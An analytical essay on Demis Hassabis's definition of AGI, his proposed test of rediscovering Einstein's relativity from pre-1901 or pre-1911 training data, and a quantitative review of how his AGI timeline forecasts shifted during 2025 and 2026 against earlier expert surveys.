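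Hassabis's definition doesn't specify which humans AGI must match, but he sets the bar at the best of them. He told the hosts of Hard Fork that a machine able to do what a typical person can do wouldn't count. According to a summary by Stellar Moments, the examples he gave Kantrowitz in January 2026 included inventing a theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, as Picasso did. He also included physical intelligence, such as elite sport and robotics. This is the best evidence that his definition has broadened, because "cognitive" doesn't obviously cover physical skills. His statements from January 2025 and February 2026 don't mention the body.

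### The Einstein test

Hassabis's best-known example of what AGI must do is to repeat one of Einstein's discoveries. In January 2025 he asked whether a system could come up with relativity "with the information that he [Einstein] had". In February 2026 he proposed a more precise test, which is to train a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it finds general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this would be AGI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

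According to The AI Corner, by June Hassabis had changed the cutoff to 1901 and the target to Einstein's work of 1905. That year Einstein published special relativity, the equation E = mc², and explanations of the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal) and Brownian motion (the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid). 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, dated the 1901 version to February, but the other accounts of Hassabis's February remarks give the cutoff as 1911.

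The two versions demand different things. In 1901 most physicists thought that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, but experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Hendrik Lorentz had tried to save the aether by proposing that moving objects shrink slightly. In 1905 Einstein did without it. He assumed that the laws of physics, including the speed of light c, are the same for everyone in steady motion. It follows that a clock moving at speed v runs slow by the factor

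γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

At 60 percent of the speed of light, γ is 1.25, so a traveller ages four years while five pass on Earth. Lorentz's equations of 1904 contain the same factor. Einstein largely contributed a new interpretation, in which the travelling clock is as correct as any other and there is no aether to define a true time.

A machine with a 1901 cutoff would lack Philipp Lenard's 1902 measurements of the photoelectric effect, which Einstein used in his paper on light. A cutoff at the end of 1904 would be closer to "the information that he had".

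With a 1911 cutoff, the training data would include special relativity and Einstein's 1907 idea that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. The machine would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time and find the equations for it, which took Einstein until November 1915. The mathematics is much harder, but Einstein has already supplied the starting point. Today's systems are better at long derivations than at choosing starting assumptions, so the 1911 version is probably easier for them.

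A system could pass either version of the test without meeting Hassabis's definition of AGI. It might discover relativity but be unable to learn a new job or run a project for a year, and his definition requires all three. A system that failed might still be as intelligent as most people, since almost everyone alive in 1905 would have failed too.

### What running it would take

The examiners would first need enough old text. A collection of 28,035 Victorian books comes to only about 2.93 billion tokens, as Willison (2026) noted in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*. The model card for *GPT-1905*, a model by the independent researcher Michael Hla, gives about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers from before 1905. A common rule of thumb for making the best use of a training budget is

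number of parameters ≈ number of tokens / 20

where the parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. By this rule, the Victorian books would support a model of about 150 million parameters and Hla's collection one of 2 billion, both tiny by current standards.

Talkie, with 13 billion parameters, was the largest of these historical models in early 2026. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report training it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They think they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But text from the 1920s contains many discussions of relativity, so a model for the Einstein test would have to be trained on less text.

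Much of the old text is also badly scanned. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions performed only 30 percent as well as those trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Talkie and GPT-1905 also learned from English text, while Einstein read and published much of his physics in German.

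Later knowledge is hard to keep out of the training data. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or an old book may have a modern introduction. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, despite a filter meant to catch anachronisms. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of GPT-1900, another of Hla's models, includes some data from after 1900.

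*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) looks for such leaks by using questions about 2,344 historical events to check whether models can answer those about events after their cutoffs. This works well for wars and elections, but it would be less likely to catch a single footnote on how Einstein later abolished the aether, and one such footnote could be enough to spoil the test.

Using a modern model and hiding what it knows would be much easier, but instructions to act as if it were 1901 don't reliably do this, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Another approach is unlearning, which is further training that suppresses particular knowledge. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) uses it to suppress a model's knowledge of famous algorithms, then gives the model different levels of hints. Unlearning relativity would be harder, because a century of physics,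 philosophy and science fiction contains traces of it.

Disguising the problem doesn't work well for relativity either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model with 20 billion parameters could pick which of two rival accounts was the real reinterpretation of the evidence. There were five cases, including Einstein against Lorentz and two that were invented. The model was right in 87 percent of 60 trials when it saw the real names, but in only 48 percent, about the rate expected from guessing, when arbitrary labels replaced them. It still got relativity right every time, because it recognised the formula for γ. On the other disguised cases, it was right in 17 of 48 trials. A stronger model might do better, but this one seems to have been remembering the answers rather than working them out.

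*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) instead uses invented worlds with their own physics. Nobody has written textbooks about these worlds, so there are no answers to leak into a model's training data. But the people who invent the worlds decide what there is to discover, which makes the task more like a puzzle than the physics of 1901.

Even a model with clean training data could get hints from the people testing it. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, Hla gave one of his models the thought experiment of a person in a closed lift. This idea set Einstein on the path to general relativity, so a model that receives it no longer has to find the most important premise. Hints can also come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to judge Talkie's answers during this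 training, and an earlier version of Talkie ended up answering in listicles. The same process could also push a model's answers towards modern physics.

Examiners can also give help by choosing among answers. If each attempt has a probability p of sounding right by luck, then

chance of at least one lucky answer in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A system with a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing relativity on each attempt has a 63 percent chance of producing it at least once in 1,000 attempts. If a physicist who already knows relativity then picks out the correct attempt, the physicist has done much of the work of finding the theory. A fair test would make the system choose its own best answer.

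The examiners would also need a rule for partial success. For general relativity, they could use the predicted bending of starlight by the Sun's gravity. In 1911 Einstein calculated a deflection of 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). His finished theory gave about 1.7, because the curvature of space adds an equal amount. A model that reached 0.83 would have got halfway, provided that Einstein's 1911 paper wasn't in its training data. Special relativity is harder to mark, since Lorentz's theory gives many of the same numbers. The examiners would have to judge whether the model's theory did without the aether or only reproduced the equations.

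### What models trained on old text have achieved

No model has come close to passing. 张 reports that Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in separate packets of energy. But it usually failed, and mainly imitated the language of old physics books.

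*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in astronomy. A model of 110 million parameters, trained on texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe, occasionally produced phrases suggesting that the Earth moves, but no coherent argument for it. One would expect such fragments from a program that recombines phrases, so the remark about pulses of light is weak evidence of discovery.

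Talkie has shown a little more ability to go beyond its training data. It has learned to write some very short Python programs from examples, although its training text predates digital computers. In one case it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues say this suggests that it understands inverse functions. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples.

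These failures are weak evidence about the best current systems, which are far larger and have learned from far more text. A model that can barely write one line of code wouldn't be expected to make a major discovery in physics. But there may never be enough text from before 1901 to train a model of today's size with today's methods. A fair test would therefore also require a system that learns much more from each page.

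Hassabis could reply that this is part of what the test should measure. If Einstein heard and read 20,000 words a day until he was 26, he took in about 190 million words, or perhaps 250 million tokens. Talkie was trained on about a thousand times as many tokens. People also learn from seeing and handling things, so the comparison understates Talkie's efficiency a little, but not by enough to make its learning look efficient.

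### Whether current methods can make the leap

Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that a bigger language model wouldn't be enough. The paper distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction works out what follows from a rule. For example, if gravity acts like acceleration, then light must bend. Induction finds a rule in many observations. Abduction proposes an explanation for something puzzling, as Einstein did when he noticed that a falling man wouldn't feel his own weight. Zahavy thinks that a language model could plausibly do the deductions if given Einstein's assumptions, but that it is "structurally incapable" of coming up with them.

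His main evidence is that Einstein had very little data. That is a good reason to think nobody could have found general relativity just by fitting curves to measurements. It doesn't establish that a language model can't propose theories, because the model also learns from thousands of earlier cases in which scientists proposed them. Those texts show habits such as looking for a hidden symmetry or dropping an unnecessary assumption. The argument better supports the claim that language models haven't yet proposed such theories than the claim that they are structurally incapable of it.

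张 describes a related test by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues, who trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, to see whether it would learn the law. The model produced a different, wrong law for each system. A model can therefore predict well without learning the simple rule behind its data. This model was specialised, though, and a general model that could write equations and check them might have done better.

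In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics by how much they add. Some are new predictions or devices, some are new laws, and a few are new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus and general relativity. They list AI discoveries of the first two kinds, but only a question mark for new frameworks. They think AI lacks the skill of posing the right questions and finding the right principles. They don't think this gap is inevitable, since researchers and companies have mostly rewarded systems for accurate predictions.

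### The Riemann hypothesis

In June 2025 Hassabis applied the same standard to mathematics. He said AI might solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each, but he denied that it could pose a conjecture as compelling as these. In November 2026, AI helped prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis.

The hypothesis is about the function

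ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum makes sense only for some values of s, but mathematicians can extend the function to nearly all complex numbers. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its remaining zeros have a real part of 1/2. These zeros control how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. If he was right, the number of primes up to x differs from a smooth estimate by at most about √x times a slowly growing factor. There are 455,052,511 primes up to 10 billion, and the estimate is too high by only 3,104.

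Hassabis thought AI might solve such a problem, and it did. The proof has little bearing on the second half of what he said, because Riemann had already supplied the conjecture. The AI also started with 167 years of partial results and general agreement that the problem was worth solving.

Hassabis had drawn this distinction before the result. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz that AGI would have to invent its own hypotheses, "not just prove existing ones". A year later he gave little weight to AI's progress on the many questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős: "Doesn't matter how many Erdos problems you solve."

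Proving and inventing overlap, however, because a long proof usually needs new ideas. In May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be one unit apart. According to 张, Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced small new abstractions rather than just searching by brute force, but added that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature. This is some evidence that AI can do a modest version of what Hassabis requires, and that its work differs from Einstein's partly in degree.

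Computers have also produced conjectures for decades. Shalyt and colleagues mention Graffiti, which made them about networks, and the Ramanujan Machine, which looks for formulas for constants such as π. A program of the second kind can try a huge number of formulas and keep those that match the constant to many digits. Roughly,

expected number of accidental matches = formulas tried × 10^(−digits checked)

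A trillion formulas checked to 50 digits should give about 10⁻³⁸ accidental matches, so nearly every match is a real pattern, but most are of little interest. The important word in Hassabis's remark is therefore "compelling", which is difficult to test. David Hilbert put Riemann's conjecture on his list of problems in 1900, 41 years after Riemann proposed it. An AI could pose an equally good conjecture tomorrow without anyone being sure of its importance by 2030. The Einstein test avoids this problem because we already know which ideas mattered.

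In January 2025 he gave a similar example from games, asking whether a system that plays Go could invent Go. A program could check whether a new game has short rules, rarely ends in a draw and rewards skill. But players would need years to find out whether the game was still interesting after they had played it 10,000 times.

### The missing capabilities

Hassabis has also listed what current systems lack, and these lists changed more than his definition did.

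| Capability | January 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Missing | Needs improvement | Not listed |
| Long-term or hierarchical planning | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Memory | Missing | Needs improvement | Missing |
| Consistency | Missing | Not listed | Missing |
| Inventing hypotheses | Missing | Missing | Not listed |
| Continual learning | Not listed | Missing | Missing |
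| World models | Not listed | Missing | Not listed |

He gave these lists in conversation, so an omission doesn't always mean he thought a problem was solved. He clearly still thought invention was missing, since he kept using the Einstein test. 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), a Chinese account from June, describes AI's next hurdle as beginning to ask questions rather than answering harder ones. Reasoning is the only item that probably dropped off the lists because of real progress.

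**Reasoning** means working through a problem in steps, where each step depends on the ones before. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence that the best systems can do this, at least where they can check their work. The results tell us less about reasoning from messy evidence, where mistakes can't be found with a proof checker.

**Hierarchical planning** means making plans on several time scales. A student may choose a career, then a degree that leads to it, then tonight's reading. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that current systems can plan on only one scale. Using several scales reduces the number of options to consider. With ten options a day, a year contains 10³⁶⁵ possible sequences of actions. Someone who picks one of ten goals for the year, then one of ten for each month, then one of ten for each day, considers only 10 + 120 + 3,650 = 3,780 options. Google's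 finding in October that people still contributed to about 88 percent of its code changes is consistent with weak long-term planning, but people may have contributed for other reasons.

**Memory** here means keeping what matters over months or years. A language model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can process at once, and companies have made these windows much longer. But doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons that a standard transformer makes between tokens, and someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day at work takes in about five million in a working year. Hassabis's answer is "Don't store everything, just store the important things." According to Sina (新浪网), he also said that long contexts alone won't give agents long-term intelligence, and that agents need consolidation, the process by which a brain turns recent experience into lasting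 knowledge. He had made much the same point about sleep in 2010.

**Continual learning** means that the model itself changes with experience, instead of only looking up notes. The main difficulty is that new learning can overwrite old learning. For example, a model might have a single parameter w, with an error of (w − 1)² on an old task and (w − 3)² on a new one. Training on the old task sets w to 1. Training on the new task then moves it to 3, which raises the error on the old task from 0 to 4. Training on both together would set w to 2, with an error of 1 on each. A real model has billions of parameters and can often do well on both tasks, but usually only if it keeps training on the old one.

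Hassabis said in January 2026 that nobody had solved continual learning for large models. He called Google's features for personalising its assistant "first baby steps". AlphaZero learned from its own games, but it isn't clear that its methods would work outside games. He has also said that learning is synonymous with intelligence, so it is odd that continual learning wasn't on his list in January 2025. He may have counted it under long-term memory.

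**Consistency** means having no surprising weak spots. In February 2026 Hassabis complained that systems that did impressive things still sometimes failed at simple mathematics. In the experiment with disguised scientific episodes, a small model was similarly uneven, perfect on relativity and no better than chance on the rest. An average can hide this kind of problem. A system that scores 100 percent on nine abilities and 20 percent on a tenth averages 92 percent, but the tenth score would keep it from meeting Hassabis's definition.

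**World models**, which predict how things move and what effects actions will have, were on the January 2026 list as a route to better planning. Hassabis pointed to video generators that can produce 10 or 20 seconds of realistic motion, and so must have learned something about how liquids flow and objects collide. The orbit experiment is a reason for caution, because its model made good predictions without learning the law behind them. A robot may not need the exact law to pick up a cup, but a system meant to discover new physics does.

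### Claims that AGI has arrived

By the time Hassabis shortened his forecast in October, some people in the industry thought AGI was already here. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had said so in March. 程 reports that Huang repeated the claim on a podcast on 6 September, then added that there was zero chance of thousands of agents building a company like Nvidia on their own. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly said that humanity had entered the era of AGI when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. That is slightly weaker than saying GPT-6 Astra is AGI, since an era can begin with early versions.

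OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. This definition is much easier to satisfy than Hassabis's because it requires "most" rather than "all", and because few paid jobs involve devising new theories of space and time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that AGI is "underdefined" and that the industry may as well agree it has "whooshed by". Hassabis replied, "I'm sure he does wish that, but it's absolutely not."

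Researchers at his own laboratory, Google DeepMind, also proposed a looser definition in 2023. Their scale runs from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman" AGI. They rated ChatGPT and Gemini as emerging AGI because both were at least as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. By that scale, a weak form of AGI existed years before any date Hassabis has forecast.

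Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because different abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. This is a problem for Hassabis's argument that the human brain proves general intelligence is possible. No single brain has produced relativity, *Guernica* and championship Go, so human brains prove that each ability is possible but not that one system can have them all. Combining them may not be a large further step for a machine, which can run several specialised models and switch between them.

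On any of these definitions, AGI can't arrive before the last ability it requires. Imagine two forecasters who both expect expert answers to written questions by 2026, most office work without supervision by 2028, continual learning by 2029, theories as original as relativity by 2031 and skilled work with a robot body by 2034. These dates are invented, but they show how much depends on the definition:

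| What AGI has to do | Date of AGI |
|---|---|
| Answer written questions like an expert | 2026 |
| Do most office work | 2028 |
| Do office work and keep learning | 2029 |
| Everything the human mind can do | 2031 |
| Everything the mind and body can do | 2034 |

The two forecasters could give dates eight years apart and still agree on when each event will happen, because they define AGI differently. Shane Legg's gap of three to six years between minimal and full AGI is a real example. Hassabis's definition also makes his October forecast bolder than Huang's or Brockman's announcements, although his date is later. If he still means a machine that could have done Einstein's work, he expects one by the end of 2029.

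## How far the predicted date moved, and how much weight it can bear

Hassabis's definition of AGI stayed nearly the same through 2025 and 2026, so we can compare the dates of his forecasts directly. The table below gives each forecast as a decimal year (2029.1, for example, is early February 2029). We count a forecast of just "2030" as 2030.5, the middle of the year, because it could mean any day in that year.

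The interview with Kantrowitz shows how the sum works. It appeared on 23 January 2025, or 2025.06, and Hassabis said AGI was three to five years away. The middle of that range is four years, so

midpoint = 2025.06 + 4 = 2029.06

| Date | What he said | Horizon in years | Implied window | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | "around 20 years" (as he recalled it in 2026) | 20 | None given | 2030.9 |
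| January 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | 3 to 5 | 2028.1 to 2030.1 | 2029.1 |
| June 2025 | "maybe 50% chance" in five to 10 years | 5 to 10 | 2030.4 to 2035.4 | 2032.9 |
| July 2025 | 50 percent chance in five years, "by 2030 let's say" | 5 | None given | 2030.6 (median) |
| January 2026 | "five to 10 years away" | 5 to 10 | 2031.1 to 2036.1 | 2033.6 |
| May 2026 | "around 2030, plus or minus a year" | 3.1 to 5.1 | 2029.5 to 2031.5 | 2030.5 |
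| July 2026 | "Around four or five years", so "around 2030" | 4 to 5 | 2030.5 to 2031.5 | 2031.0 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years (reported) | 2 to 3 | 2028.8 to 2029.8 | 2029.3 |

The July 2025 figure comes from the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. The July 2026 figure comes from Hassabis's conversation with the computer scientist Wendy Hall. According to The AI Corner, he also gave odds of about 50 percent for 2030 in that conversation. *The Future of AI* (2026), a catalogue entry for the recording, dates the conversation to 15 July rather than August.

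Between June 2025 and May 2026, the midpoint of Hassabis's forecast moved 2.4 years earlier. Sherwood News saw a significant shortening because it compared those two forecasts. But the date he predicted in May 2026 is 1.4 years later than the one he predicted in January 2025, and his October 2026 date is only about three months later. The 20-year plan, counted from DeepMind's founding in November 2010, ends about five months after the May estimate and 1.6 years after the October one.

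Kanchwala called the exact trajectory disputed because outlets cite different earlier figures. Most of the dispute is about which earlier forecast to start from.

### A fixed date, a real update or loose talk

If Hassabis has had roughly 2030 in mind all along, his predicted date should stay the same while the number of years left falls by one each year. The best evidence for this is that he gave or accepted odds of about 50 percent for AGI by 2030 in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. Over the same 12 months, the midpoints in the table rose from 2030.6 to 2033.6 and then fell to 2031.0, mainly because in January he also said "five to 10 years".

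Strictly, the odds of AGI by the end of 2030 should have fallen a little as time passed without it. If Hassabis had spread his 50 percent evenly over the five and a half years to that date, a year without AGI would have lowered it to about 45 percent. A drop that small is hard to notice in round numbers, so he could have kept saying 50 percent even if the news was only slightly better than he expected.

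A fixed date doesn't fit his "many decades" estimates of 2015 and 2016, unless he was hiding his real view. It also doesn't fit the two to three years he reportedly gave in October 2026, when mid-2030 was 3.7 years away.

If he was instead updating on evidence, his predicted date should have moved when he learned something, and his reasons should have changed with it. Something does seem to have changed in the spring of 2026. From January 2025 to February 2026, about half of his dated forecasts reached past the end of 2031. From April 2026 none did, on five occasions (counting several interviews in one week of May as one). If each occasion had still had an even chance of including the later years, the chance of five in a row without them would be 1 in 32. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because April was picked as the dividing line after the forecasts were known.

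Hassabis's own words also suggest that he revised his forecast. Kanchwala quotes him in English as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer", which is harder to read as a remark about time passing than the Ukrainian translation was.

His stated reasons changed much less than his predicted date. In July 2025 he told Fridman it was "kind of 50/50" whether AGI needed new ideas or scaling up existing methods would be enough. He gave the same odds in January and April 2026, and in July 2026 he still expected AGI to need one or two breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. If his view of the biggest uncertainty stayed the same for that year, it is hard to see why the date moved by two or three years.

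"Nearer and nearer" is also an odd thing for a careful forecaster to report. If someone is using all the evidence they have, then

current probability = P(good news) × probability after good news + P(bad news) × probability after bad news

If someone gives an event a 50 percent chance, thinks good and bad news are equally likely, and would rise to 60 percent on good news, they must drop to 40 percent on bad news. If they are confident the news will be good, they should already be near 60 percent. Several revisions in the same direction therefore mean that Hassabis either was surprised several times or reacts too slowly to news. If he reacts too slowly, his current date is probably still too late.

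The remaining possibility is that he picks numbers loosely, and that the differences between his forecasts are mostly noise. The seven midpoints since January 2025 average 2031.0, with a standard deviation of 1.7 years. Two numbers drawn at random from a spread like that typically differ by

1.7 × √2 = 2.4 years

The change from June 2025 to May 2026 is exactly this size. In a straight line fitted to the seven midpoints, the predicted date gets earlier by 0.2 years per year, with a standard error of about 1.2, which is no evidence of a trend in either direction. The fit doesn't rule out a forecaster who always says AGI is about four years away, whose predicted date would get later by one year each year.

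Loose talk explains well why Hassabis said "five to eight years" and "within the next five years" about a day apart in New Delhi. But it doesn't explain well why he repeated the 50 percent figure, or why in May he gave the same year with the same margin three times in a week.

Some of the imprecision also came from errors in quoting him. Fortune quoted him in June 2025 as saying that people would begin to colonise the galaxy "in 2030", which made his forecasts look careless. In the transcript of WIRED's video *Demis Hassabis On The Future of Work in the Age of AI* (2025), he says it would begin "in the next 20, 30 years", in answer to a question about the world in 20 or 30 years. Someone apparently turned "20, 30" into the year 2030. The Stanford transcript contains the opposite mistake.

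Up to July 2026, Hassabis's median estimate seems to have stayed near 2030, though he described it inconsistently and in the spring stopped mentioning the later years. Only the October forecast implies a real change in that median, of a little over a year from May. The evidence for that change is one reported figure and one short quotation, so it could easily be another swing like the one he made in early 2025.

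### What "plus or minus a year" implies

The May forecast is precise enough to turn into probabilities, with some assumptions. A newsletter version of the Axios interview describes 2030 as his "central estimate". Suppose his beliefs follow a normal curve centred on the middle of 2030, and that the margin of a year is one standard deviation. Then

chance of AGI by time t = Φ((t − 2030.5) / 1)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x standard deviations from its centre. The end of 2030 is half a standard deviation above the centre, and Φ(0.5) is 0.69, so he would give AGI a 69 percent chance of arriving by then. The chance for each period is:

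| Period | Chance of AGI arriving |
|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 7 percent |
| 2029 | 24 percent |
| 2030 | 38 percent |
| 2031 | 24 percent |
| After 2031 | 7 percent |

The three calendar years have a combined probability of about 87 percent. The range within one standard deviation, which has a probability of 68 percent, covers only the two years from mid-2029 to mid-2031. 2029 already had about a one-in-four chance on this curve.

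Hassabis's forecasts that name a single year are less exact than they look. He told Fridman that one way to recognise AGI would be to test a system on tens of thousands of tasks, then give a few hundred of the world's top experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. A system finished in the autumn of 2029 might therefore not count as AGI until 2030.

The 69 percent seems to contradict the 50 percent he gave for "by 2030" in January and July, but wording could explain part of the gap. The same curve gives 31 percent for AGI before the start of 2030, exactly 50 percent by the middle of the year, and 69 percent by the end. If he used "by 2030" loosely to mean "by about then", the two figures are consistent.

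Taken to mean the end of 2030, the two figures can still be reconciled if the distribution has a long late tail. Suppose Hassabis gives a probability w to a main case in which today's approach works more or less on schedule, with the curve above. In the remaining cases something important is missing, and AGI arrives well after 2031. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is then 0.69 × w, and setting this to 0.5 gives

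w = 0.5 / 0.69 = 0.72

With these numbers, 2030 is still the most likely year, but the chance that AGI arrives after 2031 rises from 7 percent to about a third. "Plus or minus a year" would then describe only the main case, in which nothing goes badly wrong. The numbers are also consistent with his even odds on whether more breakthroughs are needed. If there is a 50 percent chance that none are needed, and a 44 percent chance that researchers find them soon enough if they are, the main case has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.72.

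The same distribution could have produced most of his earlier forecasts. If the delayed cases average 2040, the average of the whole distribution is

0.72 × 2030.5 + 0.28 × 2040 ≈ 2033

The most likely year is 2030, the median is the end of 2030, and the average is about 2033. So Hassabis could have moved from the June 2025 midpoint to the May 2026 one without changing his beliefs, by reporting a different one of these figures.

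He couldn't have reached the October forecast this way. The chance of AGI arriving by late October 2029 is only 17 percent under the distribution with the late tail and 24 percent under the plain normal curve. If "two to three years" means at least an even chance by then, he must have seen evidence about three to five times as likely if AGI arrives by that date as if it doesn't. That is a substantial update, though the AI results of that autumn could perhaps justify it.

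### How well people have predicted AI before

People have been forecasting human-level AI for decades, but almost none of the forecasts come from anyone with a tested record. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people attending lectures at University College London. He asked when there would be computing with "intelligence at adult human level", according to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reprints a survey from 2012 and 2013. Most of them answered 50 years or more, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports. AGI as Hassabis defines it did not exist 50 years later, in 2022, so the majority was right.

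In *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and over a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. That range suits forecasters because it is near enough to excite people but too far off to be checked soon. They also reported that experts' dates looked no different from other people's, but the research project AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged.

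DeepMind's 20-year plan falls in the middle of that popular range, so the figure was not very informative in 2010. Hassabis differs from the usual pattern because he didn't keep predicting that AGI was 20 years away. A forecaster who keeps an early date until it is four years away risks being wrong in public, although Hassabis's estimate of "many decades" in 2015 shows that he wasn't always willing to take that risk.

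Surveys partly avoid the problem of hearing only from people who wanted to make a prediction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Their combined estimate was a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave a similar date. A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), gave a date of 2047. The same team's survey had given 2060 only a year earlier.

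| Survey | 50 percent chance of human-level AI by |
|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040 |
| 2016 | About 2061 |
| 2019 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The surveys had different respondents and slightly different questions, so the early rise from 2040 to about 2061 may not mean that anyone became more pessimistic. The researchers' 13-year drop in a single year, from 2060 to 2047, is better evidence of a change of mind, because the questions were the same and ChatGPT had come out in between. By comparison, Hassabis's earliest and latest midpoints since January 2025 are four and a half years apart.

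Wording matters even more in surveys than in Hassabis's interviews. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that when the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour instead of high-level machine intelligence, the median answer changed by more than 69 years. The two milestones are close in meaning, since a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. Many respondents evidently had no stable date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question made them think of. Answers also varied by region. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected human-level AI in about 30 years, and those from North America expected it in about 74.

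Experts' forecasts may still be useful. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* acknowledges that in politics, experts predicted less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. But it points out that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular over long periods, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable. It also notes that averaging many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than asking one person. The first point is a reason to give Hassabis's forecasts some weight, because he has watched the trends in AI for longer than almost anyone, but the second doesn't support relying on one person's estimate.

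It also noted that researchers expected many smaller milestones within ten years, which would test their judgement. Those ten years have now passed, and the results are mixed. The median researcher expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, but language models could do it by the end of 2022 or soon after. Researchers also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff by about 2022, which proved too optimistic. This record is encouraging for Hassabis's forecast if AGI needs only cognitive abilities, but less so if he also requires elite physical skills.

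A more recent question has already come out in favour of the optimists. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 percent. AI helped prove one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, 14 years before the survey's deadline. One common way to score a forecast is

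penalty = (probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The confident group's penalty is 0.04 and the doubtful group's is 0.49. A single question can't show that the confident group is better calibrated in general, but anyone who thought such a result was unlikely before 2040 should probably bring their AGI date forward too.

### Objections to Hassabis's forecasts

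Hassabis may have reasons to name 2030 other than believing it. His employer sells AI, and he told Axios that he chose provocative words to get people to prepare. But if he were adjusting the date to suit his purposes, we would expect it to vary with the audience. In 2026 he gave the same date to start-up founders in April, to journalists and a Stanford audience in May, and to a guild of information technologists in July. This suggests that he believes it, though the same date could also suit his purposes with all of them.

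His political aims also seem mixed. In October he told The Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", according to Kanchwala, who found this hard to reconcile with Hassabis's warning the week before that the industry was heading for a serious security incident unless standards rose. Someone using an early date purely to push for rules would probably not have warned about bad ones. His possible motives are a reason to pay more attention to the odds he gives than to his most dramatic phrases, but not to ignore the forecast.

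A more serious problem is that he gives short dates next to long lists of things nobody knows how to do. In January 2025 he named five such gaps to Kantrowitz, from reasoning to inventing hypotheses, and in his next answer he said AGI was three to five years away. If the gaps are independent, and each has the same chance p of closing in time, then

chance that all five close = p⁵

AGI is as likely as not if p is 87 percent, and reaching the 69 percent implied by the May forecast requires a p of 93 percent. That is a lot of confidence to have about each of five research problems, some of them decades old. In 1989, researchers described how new learning overwrites old learning in neural networks, and by the early 1990s researchers were publishing on hierarchical planning in learning systems.

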